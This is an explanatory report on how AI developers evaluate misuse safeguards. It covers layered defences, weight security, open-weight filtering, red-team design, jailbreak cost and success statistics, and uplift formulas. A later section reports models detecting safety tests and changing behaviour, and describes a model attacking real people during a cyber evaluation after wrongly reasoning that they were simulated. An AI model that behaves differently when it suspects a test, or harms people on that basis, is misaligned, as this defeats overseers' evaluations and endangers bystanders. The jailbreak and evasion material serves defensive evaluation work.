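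Identity checks and account bans slow an attacker down and add a risk of prosecution, but they do not make any single answer harder to get. Without identity checks, a banned user could open a new account in minutes, so a ban contributes little unless the developer can show that new accounts are hard to obtain. Identity checks also require legitimate users to hand over personal documents, which some do not have, and a mistaken ban can cut users off from a tool they need for work.

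An attacker banned by one company can also switch to another company's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between companies and types of risk. This weakens any estimate that treats a ban as the end of an attack, since the attacker may lose only the difference in capability between the model they were banned from and the next best one they can use.

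Vetted access instead uses identity to give trusted people more access. Anthropic's plan allows looser mitigations for some partners after an assessment of how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is. This lets a developer keep strict classifiers for the public without shutting out vaccine researchers. It also deals with the problem of invented context, because attackers cannot verify an identity just by claiming it in a prompt.

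The mitigation is then only as good as the vetting, which was often too weak on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Developers combine these mitigations so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier update from Bengio's panel, calls this strategy defence in depth and finds that it strengthens protection. The benefit is smaller when the same attacks defeat several layers.

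In a hypothetical example, three layers each let through 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks pass all three. But suppose 5% of attacks pass every layer, while each layer still lets through 10% overall. Each layer then lets through about 5.3% of the other attacks, and if those failures are independent, almost none of these attacks pass all three. The total is about 5%, which is 50 times the first estimate. A developer that tested each layer alone could not tell the two cases apart, because each layer would let through 10% in both.

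| Number of layers | Share that passes if failures are independent | Share that passes if 5% of attacks beat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

If the layers fail independently, the third layer cuts successful attacks by 90%. If they share failures, it lowers the attack success rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, and the developer would do better to look for a different kind of measure that stops some of the 5% of attacks that get past every layer.

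There are several reasons to expect mitigations to fail together. In Clymer and colleagues' sketch, the developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data of both the assistant and the classifiers, so none of them has been trained on a kind of attack that is still unreported. In Anthropic's monitoring plan, the stronger model examines only what the cheap model has flagged, so it cannot catch what the cheap model misses. A single wrong setting can also disable several layers at once, as happened on the contractor platforms.

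Attackers also choose their methods and try again. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers who get ten attempts at prompt injection (feeding a model text that overrides its instructions) succeed about 50% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would produce that figure. Once an attacker finds a method in the 5% that gets past every layer, later attempts with it may succeed almost every time.

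The safest approach is to test the mitigations together. Clymer and colleagues have the red team face all of them at once, but the developer only simulates bans, because real ones would keep interrupting the work. It tells team members when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have lost, which a separate team estimates. Testing the mitigations together captures the dependence between them, since a jailbreak that triggers no classifier also leads to no ban. To find out what one mitigation contributes, the developer can repeat the test with that mitigation switched off.

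### Protecting the weights

Developers apply classifiers, monitoring and bans on their own servers, so these measures do nothing against someone who steals the weights. The claims about all the other mitigations therefore depend on weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, lists weight security separately from the measures developers apply at deployment.

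Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, employees who want access to the weights have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. The access is temporary and comes with as few permissions as possible. The company also planned to use fake weights to expose intruders, and to hire outside testers to simulate thefts by hackers and insiders. The tests provide the evidence for a safety case. The restrictions mainly inconvenience the company's own researchers.

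A developer that claims its weights are secure also has to state which thieves the claim covers. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The sketch's argument that mitigations will stay in place has a similar gap, because it covers only removal by someone outside the company. A developer that relies on both the standard and the sketch would have no argument covering a skilled employee who copies the weights. IFP, a US think tank, has recommended that the government develop guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

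Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training their own on its answers, which is known as distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may have limited what Moonshot could copy, because they block advanced hacking requests and so keep those answers out of the training data.

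Some test results fit this explanation. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. But Moonshot may have given its model less training in hacking, so the results do not establish that the classifiers caused the gap.

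### When the weights are public

Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download are much less able to restrict access, monitor use or update their mitigations, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Users can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. According to *Beyond the Binary*, even well-meaning users can disable a model's protections by accident, and current evaluations often don't detect this.

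Knowledge removal is the main mitigation that can still work after a model's weights are published, and Moonshot relied on it for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Before releasing the weights, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

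The comparison is valuable because few developers train a second version to show what filtering contributes. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still completed 81% of the tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that its predecessor, Kimi K3, completed 33.3%. The gain from Kimi K3 to the filtered model was about five times the reduction from filtering. Filtering probably had a limited effect partly because finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing and repairing them, so a developer cannot remove all hacking ability and keep a good programming assistant.

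Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that model's to below it. This supports a claim that the release added little to what attackers could already download, but not that the model is too weak to help them or that the total risk from all such releases is small.

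Publishing a model's weights also changes the structure of the safety case. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. No developer can promise this once other people have copied the weights. The developer instead has to assess the most dangerous version that an attacker could make from the weights, with further training and better tools, for as long as copies exist. This is close to an inability argument, but it has to cover a longer period. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps that the committee wants the government to fill.

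Comparisons between open and closed models need care for the same reason. The US and UK institutes tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. An open model with lower scores may therefore give an ordinary attacker more help than a stronger closed one.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should be mainly outside models, because a model lacks the context to recognise misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model has no access to the website, where the harm is. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses work better,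 whoever wrote the message. The essay makes a similar point about biology, where most questions that a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work.

Model-level mitigations can still help despite this argument, and the essay accepts that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever the context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the best place to intervene varies and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, particularly for newer models that carry out attacks themselves. Breaking into a network step by step gives a model far more evidence of what is going on than writing a single email does, although the model may still be unable to check whether the network's owner agreed to the intrusion.

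Defences outside the model can be included in the same calculation as the other mitigations. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, the harm a model adds is the number of attempts a year, times the damage from a successful attempt, times the increase in the chance of success. Refusals and classifiers reduce that increase by making the model's help harder to get. Societal resilience, such as repairing flaws in critical infrastructure, lowers the damage or the chance of success even if the attacker gets that help.

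A developer has to estimate how a defence affects attackers both with and without the model. Suppose, as another invented example, that there are ten attempts a year, that a successful one kills 100 people, and that the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds 20 expected deaths a year. If better emergency care halves the deaths from each successful attack, the model adds only ten. If instead checks on laboratory supplies halve the chance of success for people without the model, but people with it get around the checks, the model raises the chance from 0.5% to 3%. It then adds 25 expected deaths a year, although the total with the model is still 30.

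AI can also help build this resilience. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A developer could cite this benefit to help argue that a model is safe on balance even if some people misuse it. The developer would need evidence that defenders repair flaws before attackers exploit them, which is hardest to show for older systems.

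The Frontier Model Forum has set out societal as well as technical measures against biological misuse. The societal ones usually depend on governments, hospitals or other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they impose large costs on the rest of society while developers collect the profits. A developer that relies on these measures in its safety case has to show that somebody is already paying for them and that they work.

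## Testing the mitigations

Before release, a developer can't watch real attackers try to get past its mitigations, so it runs a safeguard evaluation to measure how much effort a red team needs to get harmful requests answered.

The UK's AI Security Institute published a procedure for these tests in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State the requirement. The developer turns a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" into something the mitigations must achieve, and names the attackers it has in mind.
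2. List the mitigations. These include measures that stop users from getting harmful output, measures that keep attackers off the system altogether, and measures that keep the others working over time. The procedure leaves out security against theft of the weights.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red teams, existing sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of the evidence or check it.
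4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

A developer that states its requirement first cannot later pick one that its mitigations happen to meet. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template that turns the steps into questions for the developer.

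The procedure does not include a pass mark. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that somebody still has to decide which measurement to use and what value is good enough for a given level of risk. In their 2025 sketch, Clymer and colleagues measure how many hours an attacker would need to get past the mitigations.

### The harmful requests

Experts on the threat write the list of requests. The requests should cover every stage of the route to harm, in about the proportions a real attacker would need, since mitigations may be strong at one stage and weak at another. To estimate the proportions, the developer can consult experts or use uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

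Each request specifies a piece of information, and the red team can use any wording to get it, so the list doesn't need to include every innocent-looking way of asking.

A list of everything someone would have to ask to build a weapon is itself dangerous, so the developer may give the red team milder requests as substitutes. Clymer and colleagues would want the developer to justify this, for example by showing that it trained the mitigations to refuse the substitutes just as thoroughly as the real requests. If the training covered the substitutes better, the red team would find the mitigations harder to get past than a real attacker would.

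### Recruiting and paying the red team

Testers who don't try hard can make weak mitigations look strong, so the developer has to give the red team good reasons to succeed. In the sketch, the team has two parts. Contractors with a record of getting past mitigations earn a flat wage, which gives them a reason to keep going through weeks of failure, plus a bonus that rises with the risk their results imply. Members of the public bring a wider range of ideas. They take part through a bug bounty, an open offer to pay for reported flaws, and earn money only when they get a request answered.

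Contractors may still get bored. Clymer and colleagues would drop those who do much worse than their peers, which should keep the rest motivated. But this could also remove someone who is slow because they are trying something unusual, and the sketch relies on a diverse team to find unusual attacks.

The red team needs at least the resources a novice attacker would have, such as other AI models, research papers and a cash budget. It also needs the same information, so if the developer plans to publish a description of its mitigations at release, the red team should have that description during the test.

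Shah and colleagues would go further, because a determined attacker may put in far more effort than any paid tester. To compensate, they suggest telling the testers exactly how the mitigations work, or setting the mitigations to a looser threshold in testing than in deployment. Both changes err on the side of caution, but it is unclear how many hours of an attacker's effort they make up for.

The developer also has to avoid training its mitigations on the red team's attempts, except through the routine patching that will continue after release. Otherwise the mitigations would get better at stopping these particular testers, and the results would be weak evidence of how well the mitigations stop anyone else.

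### Grading answers and drawing the curves

A red-team member who has found the information submits the relevant parts of the model's answers, which can come from any number of conversations. A grader scores the submission from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the pre-mitigation model would give). The member sees the score and can try again until it is high enough to move on to another request.

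The unprotected model is a sensible reference point because the mitigations should not get credit for a lack of information in the model itself. But it makes scores hard to compare across models, since an answer that scores 0.5 on a strong model may help an attacker more than one that scores 1 on a weak model. Partial scores are also hard to add up. Ten half-complete answers may be worthless if they all lack the crucial step, or nearly as good as ten full answers if the rest is in a textbook.

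For each member, the developer then plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the mitigations. This evasion-cost curve shows information that an average or a refusal rate would hide. Suppose one tester gets nothing for 40 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets ten answers in the next two hours. Another tester gets one answer every four hours. After 42 hours, both have ten answers, but the next ten would take the first tester two hours and the second about 40.

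The developer combines the curves into one distribution, which gives the range of times that attackers might need for any number of requests, and extends it past the hours it tested. This extension can be very uncertain, because if nobody gets an answer in 200 hours, the first success might have come at hour 201 or hour 2,000. Clymer and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the evaluation running continuously, including after release. The developer then uses the combined distribution to convert effort into risk.

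### Adding back the time lost to bans and patches

The developer only simulates account bans in the main test, because real bans would make the results vary more from one run to the next. A separate red team measures how hard a ban is to get around by trying to get back onto the service despite the identity checks. The developer only has to do this once for each set of identity checks, and may be able to use existing studies.

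The developer then adds the lost time to the main results. If replacing an account took 12 hours in the separate test, and a tester would have been banned three times before getting a particular answer, the developer moves that answer 36 hours later on the tester's curve. The penalty also gives testers a reason to avoid detection, as a real attacker would. However, someone who has replaced one account may replace the next one faster, so adding a fixed delay per ban could overstate the time lost.

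Patching is also difficult to measure when jailbreaks are rare. The developer can patch a jailbreak only after someone has found it, so a test that turns up two jailbreaks provides only two observations of how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak and giving them to different team members, so that one discovery provides several trials.

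Patching can greatly increase the time a tester needs to get answers. In the earlier example, the tester with the universal jailbreak got ten answers in 42 hours. If the developer patches after every three answers, as in the sketch, and each new jailbreak takes another 40 hours to find, the tester needs four jailbreaks and about 162 hours. But if a small edit gets around each patch, the total stays close to 42 hours.

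### Making the test stricter or more realistic

A strict test makes the red team's job easier than a real attacker's. A realistic test gives a more accurate estimate but requires the developer to know more about how attackers behave.

| Choice | More realistic | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Order of requests | Testers follow the order an attacker would need | Testers start with whichever requests look easiest |
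| Knowledge of the answers | Testers do not know the correct answers | Testers know them, and can see where the model is wrong |
| Wrong submissions | Testers pay a heavy penalty | Testers pay no penalty, but can submit only once every five minutes |
| Useful answers per day | The number changes over the course of the attack | The number stays at the most an attacker could ever use |

A penalty for wrong submissions represents the time a real attacker would lose by acting on bad information. A novice who follows a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before realising that the model was wrong, whereas a tester whose answer is scored immediately loses almost nothing. The sketch nevertheless has no penalty and does not tell testers the answers, as in one of Anthropic's bug bounties.

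It is hard to keep testers from knowing the answers. In a continuous evaluation, they eventually see the same requests again, and they may find the answers to milder substitute requests online. The developer can avoid the problem by telling everyone the answers at the start, as long as it disqualifies anyone who simply gets the model to repeat them.

Testers who choose the order of their requests can collect the easy answers and ignore the stage of the attack where the mitigations are strongest, but a real attacker would have to get through every stage. Clymer and colleagues suggest scoring each tester on the stage where they have had the fewest requests answered. Assigning requests at random is riskier than letting testers choose, because the developer doesn't know whether a random order is easier or harder than the one an attacker would follow.

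If the strict version of the test puts risk below T, the developer can stop there. If it does not, the developer can improve the mitigations or do the extra research needed to defend a more realistic test. That research is legitimate, but reviewers should check whether the developer relaxed the test only after seeing a bad result.

### Testing the assumptions one by one

An evasion-cost curve measures how well the mitigations perform together, but it may not show which claim in the safety case is wrong. Shah and colleagues describe an approach at Google DeepMind in which the red team identifies the key assumptions behind the safety case and looks for cases where each one fails. If it finds any, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the mitigations need more work.

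One of their example assumptions is that the classifiers detect attempts to learn about the formulation step of making a biological weapon. A red team working through a general list of requests might test that step only once or twice, while a team assigned to that assumption would spend all its time on it.

The approach can also test parts of the case unrelated to jailbreaks, such as the assumption that the classifiers run on all traffic. Anthropic's classifiers were switched off on its contractor platforms for almost a year, and even skilled red teaming of the public service would not have revealed this. A tester could have sent a harmless trigger phrase through every platform and checked which ones blocked it.

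Shah and colleagues want the tests to cover every way of reaching a dangerous capability: ordinary use, services that let customers train the model further, and theft of the weights. Testers can write attacks by hand, generate them with AI, or search for them with algorithms. They can also target a single mitigation.

In October 2026, AISI published a test of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data. It found that the filtering was effective and selective, but would not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. These results would support a safety case that assumed the filtering worked, but perhaps not one that also assumed it would last.

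Assumption-led testing rarely produces a single number. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that methods for turning its results into a measurement a developer could use to decide on a release are underdeveloped. A developer can combine this testing with the evasion-cost curves, which provide the number but may not reveal a false assumption.

### What published tests have found

Anthropic ran one of the first large tests of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The public challenge of February 2025 tested a more practical version, and four people beat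 it.

Since then, the strongest mitigations have become harder to beat. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the AI Security Institute (AISI) red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40-fold. The announcement summarises AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The red team still found a way past the mitigations on every system it tested.

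Xander Davies, who leads that team, gave more detail in a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Jailbreaks took five hours for biological requests but ten minutes for other harmful requests, so a developer that reported only its biology results would mislead readers about its mitigations as a whole. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, which suggests that mitigations improve because companies invest in them, not because models become more capable.

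Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but still short compared with the two weeks or more that a misuse attempt takes in the sketch. A novice would probably need longer than the institute's experts, unless someone had already published a working jailbreak.

Attackers' tools have improved as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is close to the seven hours that Davies reported, but the tests may have differed too much to show whether progress has stalled.

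FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures an attacker's effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automated attack prompts against four models under identical conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and calculated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked across every domain cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

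The novice in the sketch has up to $30,000 and so could afford $14,000. But that estimate is a minimum, and the novice would also need tools like FAR.AI's and the skill to use them. FAR.AI also found that for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its automated attacker did. It describes the ranking as a floor because it tested only some of the known attacks.

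Other testers report how often a single attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a break rate of 1.4% per attempt on chemical weapons requests and 2.9% on biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. Attackers can keep trying, however. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on the chemical requests after about 50 attempts on Astra, or 12 on Neon.

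Some people are much better at this than others. Gray Swan also publishes competition figures in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made that many attempts with the same 2.8% chance, practically all would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did. Those who did averaged 133 successes each. Part of the difference may be that many people gave up early, but the figures are also consistent with a small group having found reusable methods. A developer would learn little about that group from an average success rate.

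A successful attack also means different things in different tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as the more restricted Mythos 5.1, but its safeguards route some requests to a weaker fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. The attackers therefore got answers from a weaker model than the one whose capabilities had made the safeguards necessary. Such answers might score well below 1 if graded against the unprotected Fable. The safeguards also affected harmless work. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

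Some prominent tests measure what models can do without mitigations. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results can support the claim that the models are dangerous enough to need mitigations, but they provide no evidence about how well the mitigations work.

Readers can't rank these results on one scale, because converting between hours, dollars and success rates requires knowing how the testers worked. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common scale for individual jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale resembles the scoring system that security engineers use for software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for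 Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes proposals for evaluating whole sets of mitigations.

### Whether models behave differently in tests

These results carry over to real use only if the model responds to testers as it would to attackers. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that it would, partly because models are poor at faking good behaviour. They also thought it unlikely that a model would have goals of its own that led it to help novices cause large-scale harm.

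Models now often infer that they may be in a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes by reading the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

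During a cyber evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. The same should apply to misuse tests, where a developer might dismiss a harmful answer because the model had guessed that the request came from a tester.

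For misuse, the more worrying possibility is that a model refuses more often when a request looks like a test. Suppose it refused 99% of harmful requests from testers but only 95% from ordinary users. Real attackers would get five times as many answers for the same number of requests, and the evasion-cost curves would greatly overstate how well the mitigations work. A model could behave this way without a hidden plan, simply because it learned during training to treat certain kinds of requests with extra care.

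The effect may be smaller here than in tests for misalignment, because the person with harmful intentions is the user, and a red-team member sends the same sort of messages as an attacker would. If those messages make the model suspicious in the test, they should make it suspicious in deployment too. The model is more likely to behave differently in the two settings when the set-up reveals that it is a test, for example through special accounts or a standard list of questions.

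The mitigations also differ in how much they depend on the model's own judgement. Refusal training depends on it completely, while bans, identity checks and separate classifiers depend on it much less because they work however the model judges its situation. Some developers also use monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers, and these depend more on the model than bans, identity checks and classifiers do. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's pre-release testing indicates that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

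Test awareness could distort the measurements of the unprotected model more. Developers use that model to decide how dangerous the capability is, and graders use its answers to define a score of 1. If the model underperforms when it detects signs of a test, the developer will underestimate the harm an attacker could do after getting past the mitigations, and will not be able to see the mistake in the red team's curves.

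A developer can check part of this directly by having some red-team members work through ordinary customer accounts, with no sign that they are testers, and comparing their results with the main team's. If both groups need about the same time to get the same requests answered, the developer has evidence that the test set-up makes little difference. This evidence would support the claim more strongly than the 2025 argument that models are bad at faking.

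## Turning test results into a risk estimate

The red team's results are in hours, but the threshold T is an amount of expected harm. Clymer and colleagues convert hours into harm with an uplift model, a short set of formulas that estimates the yearly harm attackers would cause with the protected AI assistant and subtracts the harm they would cause without it. Their reasoning is that attackers have limited time, so the hours they spend getting past the mitigations leave fewer for the attack.

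### The formulas

The risk depends on the expected number of attempts per year (a), the expected damage from a successful attempt (D), and the chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance rises the longer an attacker keeps going, so the developer needs a curve, p(t), that gives the chance of success after time t. It also needs a distribution, f(t), of the time attackers invest, because some give up after a few weeks and others continue for months. The risk is attempts times damage times the average chance of success:

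R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer estimates three versions of the curve: p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for the assistant without mitigations, and p_post for the assistant with them. Uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

The printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, but it should contain p_none according to the paper's own definitions. Using the printed version would mean subtracting the risk posed by the unprotected assistant. Because evasion time can only lower that risk, the calculated uplift would always be zero or less, however weak the mitigations were.

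The developer gets p_post by adding evasion time to the pre-mitigation curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has made, and Q is the number an attacker makes per week with the unprotected assistant, so r/Q is the working time in weeks. E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests answered despite the mitigations. It comes from the evasion-cost curves. For example, if an attacker would have a 1% chance of success after 10 weeks with the unprotected assistant, and evasion takes another 20 weeks, the attacker reaches 1% only after 30 weeks. Evasion time therefore shifts the curve of success probability over time to the right.

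### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, attackers make ten attempts a year and spend an average of ten weeks on each, and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. Each week of work adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.1 percentage points with the unprotected assistant. The average chance of success is then 0.2% without AI and 1% with the assistant, so the risk rises from 20 to 100 units of damage a year.

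If evasion takes twice as long as the work, attackers have a third of their time left for the work. The risk falls to 33.3, and the uplift is 13.3. If evasion takes half as long as the work, the risk is 66.7 and the uplift is 46.7. With T set at 20, the risk must not exceed 40, so evasion has to take at least 1.5 times as long as the work.

| Evasion time as a multiple of working time | Risk with mitigations | Uplift from the formula |
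|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | −10 |

For an attacker who works 40 hours a week and needs ten answers for each week of work, a multiple of 1.5 means six hours of evasion per answer. Mitigations that a universal jailbreak can beat may fall far short of this. If the jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the developer never patches it, an attacker with 400 hours spends less than 2% of that time on evasion.

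The developer also has to use the whole range of evasion times, because an average can greatly understate the risk. Suppose half the attackers find a working jailbreak online and lose no time, while the other half spend four times their working time on evasion. On average, evasion takes twice the working time, which would suggest an uplift of 13.3. But the first half pose the full risk of 100 and the second half a risk of 20, so the overall risk is 60 and the uplift is 40, twice the threshold.

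### Why the uplift can come out negative

In the last row of the table, evasion takes nine times the working time and the uplift is −10, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevents attacks. This happens because the formula assumes that attackers keep using the assistant even when they would do better without it. Some real attackers might waste months this way, but a developer should not rely on that.

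The simplest fix is to replace p_post(t) with the higher of p_post(t) and p_none(t). This assumes that attackers choose the better of the two routes for the time they have, so the uplift can never fall below zero.

Even this correction can understate the risk, because attackers can use the assistant for some tasks and not others. Suppose evasion takes as long as the work for the first half of an attack and nine times as long for the second half. Doing everything with the assistant would take six times as long as with the unprotected version, and doing everything without AI would take five times as long. The corrected formula therefore gives an uplift of zero. But an attacker who uses the assistant only for the first half needs 3.5 times as long, which raises the risk to 28.6 and the uplift to 8.6.

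### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. Without these adjustments, most of the errors make the risk estimate too low.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | Someone needs only a few answers | Too low |
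| The number of attempts is fixed, and they start evenly over the year | The assistant attracts new attackers, or many start when a jailbreak appears | Too low, unless the mitigations deter more people than the assistant attracts |
| Each attempt is independent | Attackers share jailbreaks or imitate a successful attack | Too low |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also helps attackers do more damage | Too low, unless monitoring leads to enough arrests to offset this |
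| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without mitigations | They skip the hardest requests and find that information elsewhere | Too low |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | They need fewer requests, or could use more | Too low in both cases |

The assumption about the number of attempts can greatly change the result. If the assistant's release increased attempts from ten to 15 a year, the risk in the example with evasion at twice the working time would rise from 33.3 to 50. With the risk without AI still at 20, the uplift would be 30 instead of 13.3. An assistant that made each successful attack 50% more damaging would have the same effect. A developer can correct for this by using separate values of a and D for the worlds with and without the assistant.

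A developer can add up the expected harm from each attempt even if the attempts are not independent, as long as the estimated chance of success is right for each one. Those estimates will be wrong if the developer measures evasion times with red-team members who work alone, while real attackers share jailbreaks.

The last assumption is harder to make conservative. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests at the most an attacker could ever use. This is cautious when the developer decides how often to patch during the test, because the red team then gets more answers out of each jailbreak. In the formula for p_post, however, a higher Q lowers the estimated uplift, because the attacker needs more answers for each week of work and so spends more time on evasion. In the example, if each answer takes four hours to get and attackers need ten per week of work, evasion takes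 as long as the work and the uplift is 30. A developer that assumed 20 answers per week would calculate an uplift of only 13.3. It is safer to use a high number for patching and a low one in the formula.

### What human trials have found

To estimate p_none and p_pre, a developer needs to know how much the unprotected assistant improves people's chances. Tests of the AI alone are a poor guide to this. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Human uplift trials address this by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The developer must then put the result into the uplift model to estimate harm.

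*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked without guidance on five tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. In that group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and finished that task about six days sooner.

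So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If these ratios applied to the whole attack in the worked example, uplift before mitigations would be about 8 at the central estimate, well below T, but 32 at the top of the interval. A developer that bears the burden of proof could not cite this trial as evidence that its model needs no mitigations.

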